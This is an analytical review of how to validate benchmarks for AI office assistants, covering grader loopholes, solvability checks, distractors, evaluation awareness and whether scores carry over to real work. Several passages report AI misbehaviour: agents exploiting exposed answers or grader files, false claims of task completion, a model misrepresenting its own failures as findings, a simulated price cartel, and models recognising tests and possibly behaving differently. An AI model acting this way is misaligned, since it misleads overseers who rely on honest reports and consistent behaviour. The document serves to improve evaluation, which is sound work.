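GPT-OSS-20b, the weakest model that Pasternak and colleagues tested, scored 0.04 on search, no better than picking documents at random. GPT-OSS-120b scored 0.13, only slightly better than returning every document.

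The "only problem" baseline is the hardest to interpret, because noticing problems is part of a proactive assistant's job. But if reading each document separately works as well as reading them all together, the test doesn't require the assistant to connect documents or decide which problem matters. Adding distractors that describe solved problems and other people's problems would make the baseline fail.

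An agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. In τ-bench, where the assistant serves customers of an airline or a shop, some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is then an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues note that an agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks for this reason, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

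The problem was smaller in the shop tasks. Zhu and colleagues estimated that 6% of them were impossible, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an empty run passes 5 of the 115 tasks. In a few tasks, an agent could also pass by copying out the whole database, because the grader looked for a piece of text from the database anywhere in the answer.

Impossible requests are worth keeping in a test because real assistants have to refuse some requests. The grader should require both a refusal and evidence that the assistant understood why the request was impossible, such as a message giving the customer the correct reason.

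AutoBuddy-Bench tests whether assistants can find and do an employee's outstanding work. An assistant that lists no tasks gets no marks, but one that finds a task and then changes nothing can still earn some. In one case described by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4 mini took an old reply as proof that the work was done, changed nothing, and scored 0.27. For document tasks, reading the relevant records is worth up to 0.2, and another 0.1 depends partly on the assistant's reported outcome. An assistant that found every task, read all the records and changed nothing could therefore score up to 0.3 on each of the 57 tasks with partial credit, or up to 0.14 on the whole benchmark.

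This floor may also reward the wrong behaviour. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.2 on a task where it stopped to ask for more material, while GPT-5.4 mini scored higher on a task it falsely claimed to have completed. The tasks were different, but the scoring rule makes such a result possible. Withholding credit for reading unless the assistant also delivers something would fix this.

Researchers can also test the grader by changing one fact in a correct answer. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports replaying a successful τ-bench run with one wrong change to the database, which lowered the score from 1 to 0. The check needs no language model, so a developer could run it on every task. τ-bench passed this check even though it also gave passing scores to empty runs, so a benchmark needs to be tested with both altered answers and empty runs.

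### PROBE's search for shortcuts

Pasternak and colleagues looked for shortcuts with adversarial filtering, which means having a model try to cheat. After each round of generation, they gave GPT-5 five tests and told it to look for patterns to exploit instead of solving the problems properly. They generated the final dataset only once GPT-5 could not solve any of the five using such patterns alone.

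This is a sensible way to find obvious giveaways, but five tests are too few to rule out less obvious ones. If 20% of the tests contained a shortcut that GPT-5 could use, five random tests would all be free of shortcuts 33% of the time. Even if 45% contained one, all five would pass about 5% of the time. Repeating the check after each round also gives a flawed generator several chances to pass by luck. To be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of tests contain a shortcut, the researchers would need about 100 tests without a failure.

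GPT-5 might miss a statistical shortcut however many tests it tried, because an assistant that sees one mailbox at a time, without labels, can't easily discover that CC lines are more common in evidence than in other documents. A classifier trained on the labelled documents from several hundred tests could learn this. It should receive only superficial features such as length, headers and the number of names, because a classifier that read the text could find the evidence legitimately. If it picked out evidence better than chance for people whose tests were not in its training data, the developer would know which feature to fix.

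Checks before publication also can't anticipate everything a capable assistant might try. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined 2,385 records of agents working on 15 benchmarks. They list shortcuts including finding published solutions, reading the grader's files and working out the structure of the program that generated the tasks. In one benchmark, Frontier Science, they found exposed answers and exploitation in 67% of the records. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, the shortcut raised scores by 0.45 to 1.00. These benchmarks are not office simulations, but the risk is similar if the assistant can reach the hidden record. Developers should therefore read a sample of successful runs as well as failed ones.

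### Whether models do better on their own family's documents

A workplace written by one company's model may be easier for that company's other models because they have similar tendencies. Pasternak and colleagues tested this by generating 53 tests with each of three models and running GPT-5 on all the tests.

| Generator model | GPT-5's search score (F1) | GPT-5's end-to-end score |
|---|---|---|
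| GPT-5-mini | 0.951 | 30.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.882 | 51.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.564 | 26.4% |

They conclude that a single generator can leave marks that help models from its own family. The search scores fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that Claude Sonnet 4 may write subtler evidence or more convincing distractors, which would make its tests harder for every model. Only one model took the tests, so the experiment cannot distinguish a family advantage from a difference in difficulty.

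The end-to-end scores are even less clear. If each test counts as a pass or a fail, the standard error of the difference between any two scores is about 9 percentage points, so the 25.5-point gap between the GPT-4.1 and Claude tests is probably real. But the gap between the two GPT generators is 21.7 points, and similarities within a model family can't explain it. GPT-5 found nearly all the evidence in GPT-5-mini's tests but did hardly better on them than on Claude's, so something other than finding the evidence made GPT-5-mini's tests difficult.

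A crossed design would separate the two explanations. Models from each family would take tests from each family, and the researcher would calculate:

family advantage = (GPT − Claude, on GPT's tests) − (GPT − Claude, on Claude's tests)

The first row below contains GPT-5's measured search scores, rounded. The other two are invented results for a Claude model.

| Model taking the test | GPT-4.1's tests | Claude Sonnet 4's tests | Family advantage |
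|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, as measured | 0.88 | 0.56 | |
| Claude model, if Claude's tests are harder for everyone | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.14 − 0.14 = 0 |
| Claude model, if each family does better on its own tests | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.32 − (−0.32) = 0.64 |

Every generator should start from the same people and problems, so that only the writing differs. The researcher should also include several models from each family, because one pair could differ for reasons unrelated to family. Search scores suit this comparison better than end-to-end scores, which depend partly on a model judge. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges tend to score answers from their own families higher, while Llama and Mistral judges do not.

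Other researchers have used crossed designs for tasks other than office work, with mixed results. *Silencer* (2025), in which seven models each wrote tests and took the others', reports that generated tests can favour the model that wrote them. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), which tests models on finding anomalies in text, reports almost no advantage for models on tests written by their own family. It takes the average accuracy of a family's own models on its tests and subtracts the average for all other models. The difference was −0.53 for GPT's tests, −0.24 for Gemini's and 2.00 for Claude's.

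This second measure is flawed because a family of strong models would appear to have an advantage on its own tests even if it did equally well on other families' tests. A weak family's advantage could also go undetected. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) describes a better measure, which compares a model's standing on its own test with its average standing on tests by other models. Whether family matters for simulated workplaces is still unknown.

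According to their appendix, Pasternak and colleagues responded to their result by using three generator models for the full benchmark, although the main text names GPT-4.1 as the primary one. Mixing generators should dilute the patterns typical of any one model family. But it could create a new shortcut if one model wrote most of the evidence and another wrote most of the distractors, because an assistant could then tell them apart by style. To prevent this, the program should choose the model that writes each document at random, regardless of whether the document is evidence.

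### Whether a person could solve the task

Removing shortcuts doesn't help if the intended solution is missing or the answer key is wrong. Pasternak and colleagues tested solvability with three people who had degrees in mathematics or computer science. A full test of about 108,000 tokens was too long for them, so the researchers shortened it to about 1,000 tokens by removing the distractors and summarising the evidence. Each person completed 25 tests.

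| Person | Identifying the problem | Choosing and specifying the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Pasternak and colleagues gave the full test to models and the short version to people. They conclude that the full test is difficult mainly because of its length, but their study doesn't separate the effect of length from the difference between models and people. Giving the models the short version as well would show how much length contributes.

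The people still lost about 30% of the marks with nothing but the relevant evidence in front of them. This could have several causes:

- The problem may have more than one defensible answer, as in the valuation case, where either the analytics firm or the IT department could be to blame.
- The summary may have left out a detail that the grader required.
- The marking may be too strict, since one wrong essential detail reduces the identification score to zero.
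- The person may have been careless, rushed by the time limit or unfamiliar with the job.

The first person lost only 0.14 on identification, compared with an average loss of 0.29, which gives a rough limit on the effect of ambiguous answers. If the three people had similar tests, then ambiguous answers, bad summaries and strict marking together probably account for no more than about half of the average loss, and the rest comes from differences between the people. More than 14% of the tests could still be ambiguous, because someone who guesses between two defensible answers will match the key half the time. With only 25 tests per person, these estimates are uncertain.

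The researchers also report substantial agreement between the three people (Fleiss' kappa of 0.714) as evidence that the task is well defined, but they do not explain what the people agreed about. Agreement about which answers were correct is hard to reconcile with identification scores as far apart as 0.86 and 0.46. If the figure means that people often gave the same answer, the key may contain errors, because many of those shared answers must have been marked wrong.

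Reading the failed answers would settle much of this. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a suitable method. It sorts 150 recorded failures from five benchmarks into four groups: real failures by the agent, correct answers that the grader rejected, broken tasks, and cases with too little evidence to decide. The three people in PROBE's study lost only about 22 identification marks between them, so a finance professional and a few other practitioners could quickly review every lost mark. They should also review some of the successes, because reviewing only failures would miss answers that should not have passed.

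### Checking solvability without people

Developers can't have people attempt every task, but they can vary the material they give a strong model. The model should be able to solve the task when given only the full evidence documents. If it fails, someone should inspect the evidence and the answer key. It should fail when given only the distractors, and if it succeeds, it is getting the answer from something other than the evidence. Removing one evidence document at a time shows whether the task requires several sources.

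This check would be particularly useful for WinSyn, the email generator of Sutradhar and colleagues, because its model writes the answers before the emails, so an answer can contain a detail that appears in none of the emails. Every question is supposed to be answerable, and the pipeline tries to link each sentence of an answer to the emails that support it. Sutradhar and colleagues did not use these links to evaluate assistants.

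Some of the tasks may not be fully solvable. The two assistants tested covered only 41–67% of the key information in the reference answers, depending on the dataset, but scored 0.75–0.88 for accuracy. The assistants may have missed relevant emails, or the emails may not contain some of the expected details. Giving an assistant exactly the emails that the links point to would distinguish these explanations. If it still left out a third of the key information, the reference answers or the judge would need correcting.

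AutoBuddy-Bench's acceptance check looks for missing outputs and incomplete requests, and verifies that the set of tasks is large enough and covers every type. The generator separately records which evidence the responsible employee can read. These checks catch incomplete tasks reliably and with little effort, but they miss requests that are complete yet confusing, such as the two about invoices.

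Results from several models can fill part of this gap. One legitimate success proves that a task is solvable, however many models fail it. Chen and colleagues use this argument for some of their published failures. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol sent a report on failed computing jobs by chat, while Claude Opus 5.5 correctly sent it by email. A task that no model completes may be faulty or just difficult. With 51 runs of the same 120 tasks, those that no run completed would be the first to give to a human expert.

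A solvable task can stop working later. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 web-browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, no longer worked because the websites had changed. This lowered one leading agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points. A generated workplace avoids this problem if it contains its own copies of everything the assistant needs.

### Adding more irrelevant material

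Developers often make a test harder by adding distractors. Pasternak and colleagues generated 100 tests at each of three distractor counts (50, 75 and 100), and search scores fell as the number of distractors rose. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 performed similarly with 50 distractors. With 100, GPT-5 scored 0.377, Opus 0.293 and Sonnet 0.256.

Part of this fall would occur even if the assistant judged each document equally well. For example, an assistant that always finds 60% of four evidence documents and wrongly returns 2% of the distractors has an F1 of 0.65 with 50 distractors and 0.57 with 100. A researcher who wants to know whether a longer mailbox impairs a model's judgement should therefore also report the share of distractors the model returns.

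A later paper, *LEGION* (Amouyal, Glick and colleagues, 2026), tested agents that investigate security incidents in a simulated company with more than 300 employees and about 600,000 recorded events. A program adds harmless events that look suspicious, such as an employee logging in while travelling. Tripling the rate of these events hardly changed the results, a very different outcome from that of the earlier experiment.

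| Condition | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Three times as many misleading harmless events | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Three times as many events of all kinds | 0.65 | 0.86 |

Precision and recall here refer to the signs of the incident that the agent listed in its report. Amouyal and colleagues ran this comparison with only one type of agent, based on GPT-5.5, in one company.

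The most likely reason for the difference is that the agents in LEGION don't read everything. Each investigation starts from an alert that includes a suspicious detail, such as an email address, and the agent queries a database for related events. Extra events about other employees may never appear in its results. The program also limits each kind of misleading event to three per employee in a given period, so tripling the rate may add few to any one employee's history. PROBE's models, by contrast, received every document at once and had no starting point. They were also older, which may explain some of their difficulty.

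Real assistants will sometimes have a starting point, such as an employee's question about why a report is late, but an assistant that checks a mailbox every morning has none. A researcher could measure how much the starting point matters by running PROBE's tests with 50 and 100 distractors twice, once unchanged and once with the assistant told the name of the stalled document.

Amouyal and colleagues also checked for two kinds of shortcut. They compared the agents with a fixed sequence of searches based on experts' standard procedures, followed by a single model call to write the report. The agents did significantly better, so the cases require more than following a routine. They then removed the tools that did some of the detection for the agent. The proportion of relevant events the agent found fell only from 0.91 to 0.88, and to 0.84 when the agent could do little more than query the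 database, so the tools had not supplied most of the answers.

Adding more distractors does not make these checks unnecessary. If every evidence email in a test had a CC line and no distractor did, a program that looked for CC lines would score just as well with 1,000 distractors as with 50, and the extra emails would lower the scores only of assistants that tried to read them.

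## Checking whether the assistant can tell that the workplace is fake

A simulated office can convince people who do the job and still be recognisable to a language model as a test. An assistant that recognises the test may act differently than it would at work, in which case its score wouldn't reflect its usual behaviour. Comparing generated mail with real mail, by eye or with a classifier, isn't enough to show whether the assistant can recognise the test, because it may notice something outside the mail, such as the wording of its instructions.

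An assistant that suspects a test could be more or less careful than it would be in a real workplace. In the valuation case, it might read every document looking for a planted problem, whereas in a real mailbox it might stop after the most recent messages. It might take more care over an invoice because it expects a grader to look, or less care because it expects no real customer to receive it.

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell a test from real use. They measure it by asking the model whether it is being tested, by looking for remarks about tests in its reasoning, and by having it sort test transcripts from real ones.

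### Asking the model

Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can distinguish tests from real use in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They had nine leading models classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources as tests or real use. The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks, according to the summary in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The agent tasks were mainly coding, not office work.

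AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Suppose a model answers five questions about each transcript, and its score is the share of answers that point to a test. If three test transcripts score 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and three real ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0, the test transcript scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

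In a study of 746 transcripts, Li and colleagues measured AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89 for 12 models. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Needham and colleagues had chosen five questions that suited GPT-4.1 and used them for every model, but Li and colleagues found that choosing questions separately for each model raised the AUROC by up to 0.08. The results also depended on which model took part in the real conversations, because every judging model rated sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than sessions with other models. A developer who compares sessions in a simulated office with real ones should therefore use the same model in both, or at least the same family.

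OpenAI made a much larger comparison with GPT-5.2, which produced all the transcripts and, in separate calls, judged them. These are some of the results in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

| Material | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
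| Tests of scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of reward hacking (cheating for a high score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| MonorepoBench, a private coding test | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
| AIME, a mathematics test | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The zeros are less reassuring than they look, because the monitor searched for remarks about tests of alignment (whether the model behaves as intended), and the researchers expected none in tests of ability. The last column, which covers metagaming, is more relevant to office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines metagaming to include reasoning about how an answer will be graded. Such reasoning was common in the coding tests, even though they had nothing to do with honesty or harm.

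### Reading the model's reasoning

Asking a model whether it is being tested probably overestimates how often it would notice unprompted, because the question suggests the possibility. Counting unprompted remarks probably underestimates this, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed models in a simulated AI company as research assistants with opportunities to sabotage safety work. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. With reasoning off, the rates were 26.5% and 12.7%. Part of the difference between two models' rates can therefore come from how much each one writes down.

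Some researchers examine the model's internal activity instead. An Anthropic study of May 2026 used a tool that describes this activity in words. According to Live in the Future, the study found signs that the model suspected a test without saying so on 26% of coding benchmark problems, 16% of safety tests involving destructive code and under 1% of real conversations. The higher rate on the coding problems suggests that undramatic scenarios can also arouse suspicion. This method requires access to the model's internals, which most developers of office benchmarks don't have.

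### Sorting test transcripts from real ones

A judge model can also compare transcripts in pairs. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed a judge one test transcript and one real transcript and asked which was more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the test transcript. A rate of 50% means the judge can't tell the test transcripts from the real ones.

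The tests came from Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for auditing models. In Petri, an auditor model creates a scenario and simulates both the user and the software that the tested model interacts with. The result resembles a small generated workplace, except that the auditor writes it while the test runs.

The win rate depends heavily on the judge. *Measuring eval awareness* reports that judges favour whichever transcript comes second, and that pairwise win rates make transcripts look more realistic than the same judge's absolute scores do, by 4–7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28–45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kissane and colleagues used Sonnet 4.5 as their main judge, so their comparisons between versions of a test are more trustworthy than the win rates themselves.

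The choice of real transcripts also matters. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests, and that it was especially suspicious of real conversations with harmful requests. For a simulated office, the right comparison would be real sessions of an assistant doing similar office work, because a comparison with casual chats would mostly test whether the judge can recognise office work.

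### Cues that models have named

Few of the published cues come from office tasks. Li and colleagues included 20 tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and published one in which the assistant builds a profit-and-loss spreadsheet. Another account comes from *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task.

| Cue | Where it occurred | Reported by |
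|---|---|---|
| A notice that the final message will be graded | The GDPval spreadsheet task | Li and colleagues |
| A clock that advances with each tool call | Simulated agent tasks | *Trilemma* |
| An exam-style question, or a request for a file called solution.py | Tests of GPT-5.2 | *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* |
| Material that is "too clean", unrealistic users, artificial pressure, inconsistent tool results | Simulated coding jobs | Kissane and colleagues |

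Models don't always agree about a cue. Claude Opus 4.6 treated the grading notice as the clearest sign of a test, while GPT-5.4 called the same task practical because real work gets reviewed too. GPT-5.4's answers about GDPval also depended on the question. Asked whether the purpose was to do practical work or to measure performance, it chose measurement at most 5% of the time, but asked whether the material came from a benchmark or from real use, it chose the benchmark more than 89% of the time. It may have seen the tasks as real work that somebody had put into a benchmark.

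None of these accounts describes a model citing a stock name, a mailbox with too little irrelevant mail or an unusually tidy error message as a sign that the workplace is fake. These cues are plausible, and researchers already tell judges to look for similar ones. For example, a rubric in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) lowers a scenario's realism score for generic names such as "Tech Company" and for tool results with suspiciously convenient information. But the researchers chose those cues, so the rubric isn't evidence that assistants notice them.

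PROBE would probably be easy to recognise as a test from its answer format alone, even if its emails were more convincing, because few managers would ask an assistant to pick one action from a list.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The strongest evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour comes from experiments that manipulate recognition directly. Li and colleagues cite several in which altering the internal activity associated with recognition changed the model's safety-related behaviour. Anthropic declined to publish full results for a set of three extreme scenarios because Claude Haiku 4.5 often remarked that they were tests. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the results might not represent behaviour in real situations of that kind.

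Comparing runs where the model suspected a test with runs where it didn't gives weaker evidence. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark of robot control, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The hazards may have been more obvious in the episodes where it was suspicious, and the paper reports no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes. A model that recognises a test can also misjudge what the test rewards. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer, then guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured.

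Claude Opus 4.6 ran a simulated vending-machine business, a test closer to office work, and wrote of "in-game time", according to Claude World. It also formed a cartel with its rivals to fix prices. Andon Labs, which ran the test, thinks the model had probably realised that it was in a simulation and misbehaved partly for that reason, Radio Royal reported. But the model had instructions to do whatever it took, which could explain the cartel even if it hadn't realised the business was simulated.

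Other results suggest that recognizing a test often has little effect on behavior. Kissane and colleagues made their coding tests much more realistic and found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, reports that a model's ability to detect a test can be a poor guide to whether it behaves differently in one.

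Recognising the test is also likely to affect results less on ordinary office tasks than on tests of honesty or harm. A model can pass an honesty test it recognises by being honest only during that test, but in PROBE it still has to find the ticket number. It also starts with the information that there is a problem to find, so suspecting a test would add little.

Suspicion is also less of a problem if the assistant is equally suspicious in real use. Souly and colleagues point out that when a test contains the same tasks as real use, any suspicion caused by the tasks themselves should arise in both. This argument applies better to a test involving a late report than to one offering an opportunity for sabotage, which an assistant would seldom encounter in real use.

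But office benchmarks also measure conduct. Chen and colleagues recorded how often assistants on AutoBuddy-Bench stopped to ask questions or falsely claimed to have finished. An assistant could change either habit without a change in skill, and could also search less thoroughly when it thinks nobody is checking. Measures of conduct are the most likely to differ between a test and a real office.

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of evaluation awareness for PROBE, AutoBuddy-Bench, OfficeTown or any other generated workplace. A developer could run the same tasks with and without one cue, such as a notice about grading, and compare scores and conduct. Suppose false claims of completion rose from 27.5%, GPT-5.4 mini's rate on AutoBuddy-Bench, to 35% when the notice was absent. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the developer would need about 600 independent attempts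 at each version, the number in five runs of the 120 tasks.

### Making the test harder to recognise

The remedies tested so far mostly come from audits of coding assistants. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests two. In the first, the auditor writes four drafts of each message or tool result, revises each draft twice using criticism from a copy of the model under test, and keeps the version the copy rates most realistic. In the second, the model under test runs inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, instead of an imitation.

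| Remedy | Judge | Realism win rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Real system prompts, tool descriptions and code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6% → 32.8% |
| Drafting and revising each step | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% → 26% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% → 7% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 1% → 6% |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% → 23% |
| Real coding software | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9% → 21% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0.1% → 3% |
| Simulated tools with access to real records | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% → 49.5% |

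The first row comes from Kissane and colleagues and the last from OpenAI. The studies used different real transcripts, so the table can't be used to rank the remedies. OpenAI's result of almost 50% is also for an easier task than inventing a whole office. Its simulator continued employees' real coding sessions for one turn, with access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool results.

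OpenAI used a similar method for chats, replaying real conversations and having a new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that outside researchers have less access to such data. This lack of access is also the usual reason for generating a workplace. A developer without real mail could still use real material that contains no personal information, such as tool descriptions and error formats.

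More realistic wording alone may do little to hide that a workplace is fake. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* reports that more realistic user messages did not make whole audits harder to recognize, because the harmful scenarios and the unnatural course of the conversations still showed that they were tests.

Ordinary tasks avoid the first of these problems, but the evidence is mixed on whether that is enough. Souly and colleagues ran everyday coding tasks in their realistic imitation of Claude Code, and the best model picked out the test only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ahlqvist and colleagues later recreated 50 real coding sessions. With either remedy alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 mistook the test for the real session in fewer than 20% of pairs. These later models may be better at spotting tests, and comparing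 two versions of the same task may make small flaws easier to see.

Realism can also change what a test measures. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) revised its scenarios and added a filter that sends implausible steps back for rewriting. Together, these changes reduced remarks about being tested by a median of 47.3% on Claude models. But several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, apparently because the revisions surrounded the opportunities with mundane material and the models missed them. A proactive assistant could score lower in a more realistic office because the late report is harder to find, so developers would need to check again that the tasks are solvable.

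Ahlqvist and colleagues found a similar side effect. As their method made the audits more realistic, the audits drifted from the intended scenario, especially with GPT-5.5. In a generated workplace, this drift could make the documents contradict the hidden record. A developer who used this method would have to limit revisions to wording and formatting, and use a program to check that names, dates and amounts had not changed.

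## Finding out whether scores carry over to real work

Suppose two assistants complete 70% and 50% of the tasks in a generated workplace but 40% and 25% in a real one. The generated workplace ranks the assistants correctly but overstates how well both do in the real office. The ranking is enough for a firm that only needs to choose the better assistant. But a firm deciding whether to let an assistant send invoices unsupervised needs to know how often it would get them right, so it couldn't rely on the scores from the generated workplace.

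No published study appears to have given the same models matched tasks in a generated workplace and a real one. The available evidence is indirect and comes from an experiment on learning from simulated work and from comparisons between tests that were not designed to match.

### Learning from a month of simulated work

Ge and colleagues generated the contents of invented people's computers and tested whether practice on these computers improves an assistant's work elsewhere. They simulated a project of about a month on each of 1,000 computers.

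A set-up agent writes the objectives for each computer. The invented financial adviser has five to complete between 5 and 30 January 2026, including updating the firm's three model portfolios and preparing a set of documents for a new client. The set-up agent also creates colleagues, who hold files that the adviser can't see until the colleagues share them. The adviser's manager has written down which portfolio changes need extra analysis, and a junior associate deliberately mixes up units in spreadsheets.

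A second agent then plays the adviser. It plans a week at a time and works through each day in a separate session, which starts with the log of earlier work and any new replies. The average project took 2,272 turns and 8.6 hours, and included about 31 messages to and from colleagues.

Ge and colleagues set 100 computers aside for testing. For the project on each of the other 900, a model reported what had gone well and badly. A model then grouped the lessons by occupation, counted how often each one came up, and turned the most common in each occupation into a "skill", a file of written advice that an agent can consult without any change to its underlying model. The skill for financial analysts, for example, includes advice to mark unverified figures visibly, because a plausible wrong number is more dangerous than an obvious gap.

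| Test | Average score without and with the skill | Direct comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 100 held-out computers | 61.6% → 68.6% | Better with the skill on 83, worse on 17 |
| 220 professional tasks from GDPval | Not scored this way | Better with the skill on 105, worse on 67, tied on 48 |

GDPval is the more informative test because its tasks are very different from the simulated projects. Each GDPval task has about one reference file and took the agent 17 minutes on average. The improvement is modest but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). The agent with the skill won 59% of the comparisons, counting ties as half a win. The skills came from projects run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and helped Claude Haiku and Claude Opus less.

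The result on the held-out computers depends more on the generated setting. In the published rubric for one of the adviser's deliverables, 24 of the 55 items come from exchanges with simulated colleagues. An agent that learned from a skill what these colleagues like could score higher without becoming more useful to anyone else.

More simulations produced better skills. Skills from 10 computers did not help, while those from 100, 500 and 900 won on 64%, 75% and 83% of the held-out computers. So adding advice does not by itself improve results. But Ge and colleagues did not test the simplest alternative, which is to have a model write advice for each occupation without running any simulations. Some of the gain may come from writing down professional knowledge that the model already had.

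### Why useful practice material can make a poor test

The GDPval result is good evidence that the generated computers contain lessons that apply elsewhere, but weak evidence that they would make a valid test. A valid test has to rank different models correctly, and every comparison here is between a model with advice and the same model without it.

A simulated workplace can easily be useful for training but misleading as a test. If the generated files contain many totals that don't add up, an agent that practises on them learns to check totals, which helps in any office. But on a test made from the same files, models that are good at arithmetic would score higher than models that are good at working out what a terse manager wants, even if understanding the manager mattered more in real offices.

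The experiment provides a little evidence about ranking. Sonnet with the skill and Sonnet without it can be treated as two assistants, and the generated computers and GDPval rank them in the same order. But with only one pair, two unrelated tests would give the same order half the time.

Running several models on the held-out computers and comparing their ranking with GDPval's would be much more informative. Running ten models on 100 computers would take about as much agent time as the original 1,000 projects. Ge and colleagues have released 100 of their computers, so another group could do this.

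### Tests built from professionals' work

Professionals provide GDPval's tasks and the files needed for each one. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, runs a version called GDPval-AA, which rates models by comparing their work in pairs. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has a fixed rating of 1600. By the usual formula for such ratings, Opus should win about 82% of comparisons between the two. The ratings rank models but don't measure whether their work is acceptable, since a client may still reject the better of two pieces of work.

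APEX-Agents is closer to a generated workplace. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) report in *APEX–Agents* that investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers created the benchmark's tasks. Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents* explains that professionals also built the simulated projects around the tasks. The benchmark therefore shows how models do in workplaces that experts invented, not in real ones. The current version has 240 tasks in 31 projects, with files, email, chat and a calendar, according to *APEX-Agents 1.1* by Mercor, the company behind the benchmark.

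Gemini 4 Carbon leads the APEX-Agents leaderboard with 84.2%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. The leaderboard ranks models by the average share of marking criteria they meet. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* distinguishes this from the share of tasks on which a model meets every criterion, which can be much lower. A typical task has four criteria, and a model that met each one 84.2% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all four on about half of the tasks (0.842⁴ ≈ 0.50).

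AA-Briefcase, another test by Artificial Analysis, shows that the two measures can be far apart. Its projects would take weeks, and their evidence is spread across thousands of files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that Claude Fable 5 met the largest share of criteria when the test came out, but met all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks.

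The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each model's work with what a paid professional delivered. The best model at the benchmark's release matched the professional on 2.5% of projects, and Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

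Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models each attempted 11 tasks once, such as designing graphics and planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round, meeting 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not mean the models could do 65% of the job, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was studying. A scoring system that gave credit for each completed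 step could rate such work highly.

| Test | Result for a leading model | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | 1866 | How often the model beats other models |
| APEX-Agents | 84.2% | Average share of criteria met |
| Epoch's own tasks, October | 65% | Average share of an employee's criteria met |
| Remote Labor Index | 15.8% | Share of projects at least as good as a professional's |
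| AA-Briefcase, at its release | 3% | Share of tasks with every criterion met |

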